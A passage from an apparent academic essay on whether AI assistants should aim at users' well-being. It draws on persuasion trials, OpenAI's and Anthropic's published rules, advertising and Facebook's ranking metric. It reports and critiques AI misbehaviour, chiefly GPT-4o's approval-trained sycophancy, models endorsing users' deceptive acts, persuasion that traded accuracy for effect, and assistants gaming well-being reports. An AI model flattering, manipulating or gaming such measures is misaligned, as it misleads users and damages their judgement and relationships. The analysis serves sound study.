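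This supports Ivanković and Moles in one way, because a designer could aim to reduce an assistant's influence on political opinions by making its replies shorter and slower. It also complicates the comparison between the two firms whose assistants give a nurse long answers. If these findings extend to her questions, and longer answers contain more facts, even the assistant with no aims for her will be more persuasive than one that answers in a line, whatever it persuades her of.

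Neither persuasion study compared AI that was trying to persuade with an assistant that discussed the same issue without taking sides. The comparisons were with conversations about something else or with no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the later paper that ordinary political conversations with chatbots can also shift people's views. Averages can hide this kind of influence. If an assistant with no aim moved half its users ten points towards a policy and the other half ten points away, the average shift would be zero, even though every user's view had changed. The experiments therefore show that an aim gives influence a direction and that some ways of pursuing the aim make it stronger in that direction, but they can't show that aimed assistants change people more overall.

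### Persuading and helping

Persuading someone of an assigned position is also quite different from trying to make her life go well. The models in these experiments had to argue for their position whether or not it was right, and participants hadn't asked anyone to change their minds. Someone who asks for help to drink less wants the influence to succeed and can say whether it is helping. The assistant's designers could also require it to be accurate as well as effective.

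*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) is closer to that situation. It tested a chatbot designed to change how people think about a break-up, and followed up after a week. It reports that one session reduced users' distress. Of those who used the chatbot and completed the survey, 62 per cent described a moment of sudden insight, compared with 19 per cent of a control group. But the control group used an app without a conversation, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the chatbot's aim. A friendly conversation with no such aim might have helped too.

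The later persuasion paper also tested persuasion for a charitable cause. People talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect. The experiment therefore found no evidence that the AI had made people more generous in the long run. That should discourage designers who hope to improve people's characters, although nobody would expect much from a single ten-minute conversation.

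The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to flourishing, since changing someone's answer to a policy question is likely to be easier than changing how she treats her friends. The loss of accuracy is more relevant, because it came from selecting whatever changed people most, and a firm could make the same mistake with a kinder goal. If it rewarded an assistant whenever users decided to see a doctor, the assistant might learn to overwhelm them with medical claims, some of them false. VanderWeele and Teubner's designers could avoid this by judging the advice itself, but then they would be relying on their own view of good advice rather than on evidence of how it affected people.

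### What designers can forecast

Carolyn needs only a good record of predicting how her customers will respond as a group. Designers could probably predict users' average opinions straight after use that well. Several experiments found that people move towards a slant, whether it appears in suggested words, a summary or a conversation. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI did better on all ten issues tested. A firm with two finished assistants could measure which way each one leans and how many claims it makes, then reasonably guess which would move opinions further.

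Predicting what a training method will do is harder. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate the most persuasive conversations in their data, and the models became about five percentage points more accurate but no more persuasive. They learned this by testing the finished models on thousands of people. A designer who hasn't run such a test is more like Bridget, who knows what only some of her layouts will do.

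A test also covers only the effects it measures. If OpenAI had looked only at loneliness in the four-week trial, it would have found no sign that the topic of conversation mattered. The preferences that Shi and colleagues studied suggested that the topic did matter.

Designers also know much less about individuals than about averages. In the comparison with human persuaders, 48 per cent of those who had opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to the AI. A firm could forecast that about half of such opponents would change sides, but probably not which ones. In the earlier experiments, giving the models information about participants' existing views, and in some versions their demographics and politics, added less than half a point to persuasiveness on average. The same arguments may work on most people, or the models may have been unable to tell which would work on whom.

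This matters little to Ivanković and Moles's argument but is a serious problem for someone who aims at flourishing. A greater willingness to confide in AI might help a widower who has nobody to talk to but harm a husband who stops talking to his wife. A designer who knows only the average doesn't know whether the assistant is helping either man.

Trials of this size would also miss rare disasters. Suppose one user in 10,000 developed a delusion like Allan Brooks's. A trial with 981 people would have about a 91 per cent chance of including no such case, yet among 100 million users there would be 10,000. A firm might find them in its records of conversations, but by then the harm would have started. To choose between two versions of an assistant based on this risk, the firm would also have to know how often each one caused such delusions.

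Forecasts become much weaker over longer periods. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the comparison with human persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about a single conversation, but people return to their assistants every day, and the researchers say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or increase these effects.

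Longer trials would help, but assistants change while researchers are studying them. The two releases of GPT-4o that differed so much in persuasiveness came out less than eight months apart, so a ten-month follow-up of the earlier one's users would have ended after the later one was released. To learn how an assistant affects its users' friendships over two years, a firm would have to leave it unchanged for that long or rely on a forecast about a version it no longer sells.

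## What guides assistants now, and whether a well-being aim would do better

A firm has to decide how its assistant should answer lonely users now, without waiting two years to learn how the assistant affects people's friendships. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, have both published long accounts of how their assistants should treat people, so on many points somebody has already chosen the assistant's influence. The third step of the inevitability argument, which says that chance or commercial incentive settles that influence wherever nobody chooses it, applies only to the remaining points.

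### Two sets of rules

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and uses it in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a rulebook with short examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI intends it mainly for people and revises it often.

Anthropic's approach to well-being comes close to what Laukkonen and colleagues recommend. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". If a user says his boss will fire him unless he fixes some code, Claude should fix the code and might consider whether to mention the stress. Anthropic adds that this care must not be paternalistic or dishonest.

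OpenAI is more reluctant. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This resembles the objection that a software company has no standing to improve its customers.

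But OpenAI's Model Spec also tells the assistant to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that people lean slightly towards being kind, seeking the truth, fulfilling their potential and wanting humanity to flourish. Users' instructions override this assumption. OpenAI presents it as a guess about what people already want, whereas Anthropic treats flourishing as something to care about on their behalf. These approaches can lead to the same answer. OpenAI lets its assistant politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, as long as the user has the last word, and Anthropic wants much the same from Claude.

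OpenAI's position on steering users has changed. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the company told its assistant not to try to change anyone's mind and to "inform, not influence". If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI asked the public whether this might reinforce misinformation. The rule was impossible to follow literally, because telling people what scientists think will influence some of them.

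By October 2025 OpenAI's rule was narrower. The assistant must never steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and its goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". OpenAI counts selective emphasis as steering. Like Mrs Jones's lawyers, an assistant can't avoid emphasizing some things over others, so the rule makes sense only as a ban on emphasis that serves an agenda. On that reading, OpenAI agrees with the critics that designers can decline to aim an influence they can't avoid having. It makes an exception when a user endorses the attempt to influence him. If he writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change his mind, the assistant should argue for taxes.

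Business customers can have agendas too. OpenAI lets a company that builds on its models instruct the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and acknowledges that the people using it may not know about the instruction. Anthropic similarly lets its business customers restrict what Claude does. If one of them tells Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, Claude should generally comply, even though such a discussion might serve a user's well-being.

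Anthropic wants Claude to draw on what people have long recognised as good for one another, so that Anthropic doesn't impose its own idea of a good life. Most people think that flattery and isolation do harm, that moralising is disrespectful, and that honesty and support for someone's growth show care. Amanda Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution, said in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), "We like people looking out for us without being paternalistic."

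This shared wisdom helps an assistant avoid flattery, which few people defend. It is less useful for the man who wants help turning down a promotion, because supporting his growth might mean questioning his decision, while avoiding paternalism might mean writing the letter. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. That would give outsiders a firmer standard for judging the company, but it wouldn't settle what an assistant should say about the promotion either.

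The two companies almost swap positions on dependence. Anthropic accepts any reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply it unless they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about them having other support.

OpenAI is stricter. In October 2025, it made explicit that its models should support and respect users' relationships with other people. It gave this rule its highest authority, so no instruction from a user or a business customer can override it. In one of its examples, a user feels like giving up on all his friends because they never understand him. The assistant should sympathise, warn him that talking to nobody might make him lonelier, and ask whether he has told his friends how he feels. A user who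 is content with solitude can't turn the rule off, even if he would endorse his solitude on reflection.

Both companies reject engagement for its own sake. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and wants people to leave "feeling better off". OpenAI forbids its assistant to pursue revenue. If a user who is short of money asks about upgrading for a few coding hints, the assistant should tell her that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI has also committed not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site". To apply that standard, it has to decide which hours with ChatGPT do people good, even though it doesn't want to judge how its users should live.

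### From rules to behaviour

Written rules are only statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully follow them. Some of its rules describe how it hopes its models will behave within about three months. Training sometimes accidentally teaches the opposite of a rule, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then go wrong in a new situation.

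Training towards a rule can still make a large difference. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, compliance with the rules on emotional dependence rose from 50 to 97 per cent in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI assessed its own model, and better answers don't prove that users became less dependent. But neither chance nor commerce explains such a large change in that direction.

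OpenAI still had commercial aims. The Decoder also reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. Within a year, the company had also trained its assistant to send users back to their friends.

### When users like what harms them

The overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong in a different way. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update seemed useful by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree. The update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it early seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had already published rules against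 sycophancy, but it had no specific test for it and released the update anyway.

OpenAI aimed to satisfy users rather than leave their development to chance, and it treated their approval as evidence that the answers were good. Williams and colleagues had shown with simulated users how a model can learn to win approval without deserving it. The GPT-4o update brought a milder version of this problem to real users, and OpenAI didn't need a plan to exploit them for that to happen.

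*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why approval is such a poor guide. When users described something they had done, the 11 language models in the study endorsed it about 50 per cent more often than people did, even if the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, who received either sycophantic answers about a personal conflict or answers that allowed for disagreement. In one experiment, participants talked to the assistant about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

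These are intentions after a single conversation, and some participants may have made up with the other person anyway. Still, the answers damaged the judgement users would need to rate them fairly. The same problem arose with Bob, who approved of the videos that had converted him. If a firm trained on such ratings, its satisfaction scores could rise while its customers fell out with their families.

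A study Anthropic published in January 2026 found something similar in ordinary use. The researchers had an AI system sort about 1.5 million conversations with Claude by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The scale for beliefs runs from accurate and suitably humble answers, through validation of doubtful beliefs, to confirmation of delusions. The researchers distinguished people who ask for direction on small matters, such as whether to send a message now, from people who delegate all their decisions. They also looked for circumstances that make distortion more likely, such as attachment to Claude or a personal crisis.

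Severe potential for distortion was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But a service with ten million conversations a day would still have more than 7,000 daily with severe potential to distort beliefs.

Users tended to rate conversations more highly than usual when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. They gave lower ratings than usual when there were signs that they had acted on distorted value judgements or on Claude's decisions, for example by sending a message it had written for them and regretting it. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave high ratings, as Allan Brooks might well have done before he realised his own were false.

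The researchers measured the potential for harm more than harm itself, since transcripts seldom show what someone did afterwards. The AI system that sorted the conversations will also have made mistakes. The conversations predate Anthropic's publication of its constitution, so they don't test it. They do suggest that ratings are least reliable as a warning when users most need one, as in cases like Brooks's.

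### Advertising

A firm that sells advertising has a more obvious reason to want people's time. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with US adults on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan. The month before, it had promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the answers. It had also promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations, and that no ads would appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health or politics. It also said it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

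These promises mainly stop advertisers from buying a mention in the answer itself, which would be like suppliers bribing Carolyn to put their food at the front. But every extra conversation is another chance to show an ad, so OpenAI earns more from an assistant that people keep coming back to. It could end up with such an assistant by keeping whichever version people used more. Although people outside the company can see where an ad appears, they can't easily find out why OpenAI chose one version over another.

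Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude would remain free of ads because ads would create an incentive to optimise for engagement, though it left itself room to reconsider. Refusing ads weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because a company that relies on subscriptions also needs to keep its customers.

The third step of the inevitability argument therefore leaves out that designers choose some of their assistants' influence through rules, and that commerce affects which rules they can afford and how carefully they check them. In the GPT-4o case, the harm came from OpenAI's deliberate choice to measure success by thumbs-up ratings, which were the wrong measure. Aiming at well-being instead of commerce would not have prevented that kind of mistake if OpenAI had still relied on those ratings.

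### Well-being as a target

Facebook tried something close to this replacement. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive reading and watching. He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for us, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

The Wall Street Journal described what followed in *The Facebook Files* (2021), its reports on leaked company documents. Facebook measured meaningful interactions by giving each post points for the responses it received. At first, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30, before adjustments for how close the people were to each other. At those values, a photograph of a new baby with 100 likes would score 100 points, while a political insult with four substantial comments would score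 120.

Facebook researchers reportedly warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well under the new system. Misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Staff proposed changes to reduce this, but according to the Journal, Zuckerberg resisted some of them because they might have reduced interactions. A Facebook executive replied that any ranking system risks promoting some objectionable material.

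This is weak evidence against a sincere aim at well-being, because Facebook had mixed motives. The Journal reported that the company was also worried about a decline in commenting and posting. But even a firm with purer motives would have needed something to measure, and comments are much easier to measure than friendship. Once Facebook rewarded comments, publishers had a reason to produce whatever attracted comments. An assistant trained to increase signs of well-being could discover such shortcuts by itself.

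The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a trial with 2,302 people in Britain to test whether personal advice from AI improves well-being (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*). Some talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about lighter subjects such as their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75 per cent of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

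So an assistant can influence what most people do and leave them, on average, no happier. Its power over users doesn't show that it could make them flourish. The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless, though. A conversation about hobbies with a friendly assistant may have some benefit of its own, and three weeks is a short time to feel the effects of a career change. Also, no one had trained GPT-4o specifically to improve well-being. A model with that training might do better, but its designers would have to run a similar trial to find out.

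Most developers would find it cheaper to score the answers. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard et al., 2025) does this with the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions on seven aspects of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. Other language models judge the answers. The benchmark combines the results with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven scores. A model that scored 90 on finances and 40 on relationships would have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60, so excellent answers about money can't fully make up for poor ones about relationships.

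None of the 28 models tested scored 90 out of 100, the level the researchers regard as good enough. The best scored 72, and models did worst on faith, character and meaning. The low scores might mean that assistants neglect important parts of life, or that they sensibly hold back on subjects where people disagree. An atheist might prefer the assistant that scores badly on faith. VanderWeele and Teubner's list of six goods has no separate place for faith, so two groups who both want AI to support flourishing would mark the same answer differently.

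The benchmark also rates answers without measuring their effects on readers, so an assistant could score highly for good advice without improving anyone's life. The British trial suggests how much advice quality and effects can differ, since the researchers found that GPT-4o's advice rarely broke safety guidelines.

Rewarding an assistant when users later reported greater well-being would give it an incentive to influence those reports. It might do this by helping people, or by persuading them to expect less from life. Designers could reduce the problem by training the assistant on judgements of its answers and then testing the finished version in trials, as long as they don't simply keep whichever version produces the best reports.

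### Alternatives the dilemma omits

Someone who accepts that chance and commerce are bad guides can still reject flourishing as the aim. The simplest alternative is to find and remove an incentive known to do harm. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a release, even when its other measures looked good. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. Choosing between designs by lot would ignore what is known about particular harms, and capping how far users may change would limit good changes along with bad ones.

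Cheng and colleagues' experiments support this approach, because the assistant that was willing to disagree did less damage to people's relationships without anyone having to define a good relationship. A developer can object to sycophancy on grounds of honesty alone. If a user has treated his sister badly and asks what the assistant thinks, it should tell him, but it doesn't need a plan for bringing the family together.

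Removing a bad incentive still leaves some decisions to the designer. OpenAI had to decide how agreeable is too agreeable, and people who use an assistant to practise a speech may want more encouragement than people who use it to check a contract. Something else must guide training once thumbs-up ratings have less weight. Correcting one behaviour can also change others. Anthropic worries that if it taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might generalise this into caring more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. If that is right, a designer who only wants to prevent a harm may end up changing how the assistant behaves in general, and so how it influences users.

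Laukkonen and colleagues favour another option, selling different kinds of assistant and letting people choose. OpenAI also relies on competition when it gives business customers wide freedom, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose business to rivals.

Choice works well for the nurse, who knows she wants short answers and will notice if she doesn't get them. It protects people less well against influence they enjoy. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the assistant that flattered them, so competition could reward the worse assistant. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Those users may have known better than OpenAI what was good for them, but we can't tell from what sells, because customers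 will pay for an assistant whether they are satisfied with it or dependent on it.

The designer also decides which options users have and what they get if they never choose. One partial remedy is to make some options harder to drift into. OpenAI lets users change the assistant's tone through hints and context, but they have to ask explicitly before it will depart from truthfulness. A user can still request a flattering poem, but the assistant is less likely to start flattering him just because he once seemed pleased by a compliment.

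Governments also set rules. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A firm can break this rule even if the distortion was only a side effect, but only if it used one of these techniques. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

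Such laws meet Schmidt's demand for democratic control better than a company's own rules can, because voters who dislike the three-hour reminder can try to elect someone who will repeal it. OpenAI publishes its rules, invites criticism and has changed some of them in response, but its own staff approve the final text.

However, lawmakers can describe serious harms more easily than good conversations, and a liberal government has Rawls's reasons not to tell its citizens how to live. That leaves the designer to decide most of an assistant's behaviour, which involves neither serious harm nor a complete account of the good life. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that he is feeling a little lonely tonight. No law dictates the reply, he has chosen no settings, and the assistant can be kind without flattering him. OpenAI wants the assistant to say it is sorry and offer to talk about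 whatever he likes, but forbids it to say it wishes it could hold him. A designer who also wanted him to have more friends might have the assistant ask whether there is anyone he could call.
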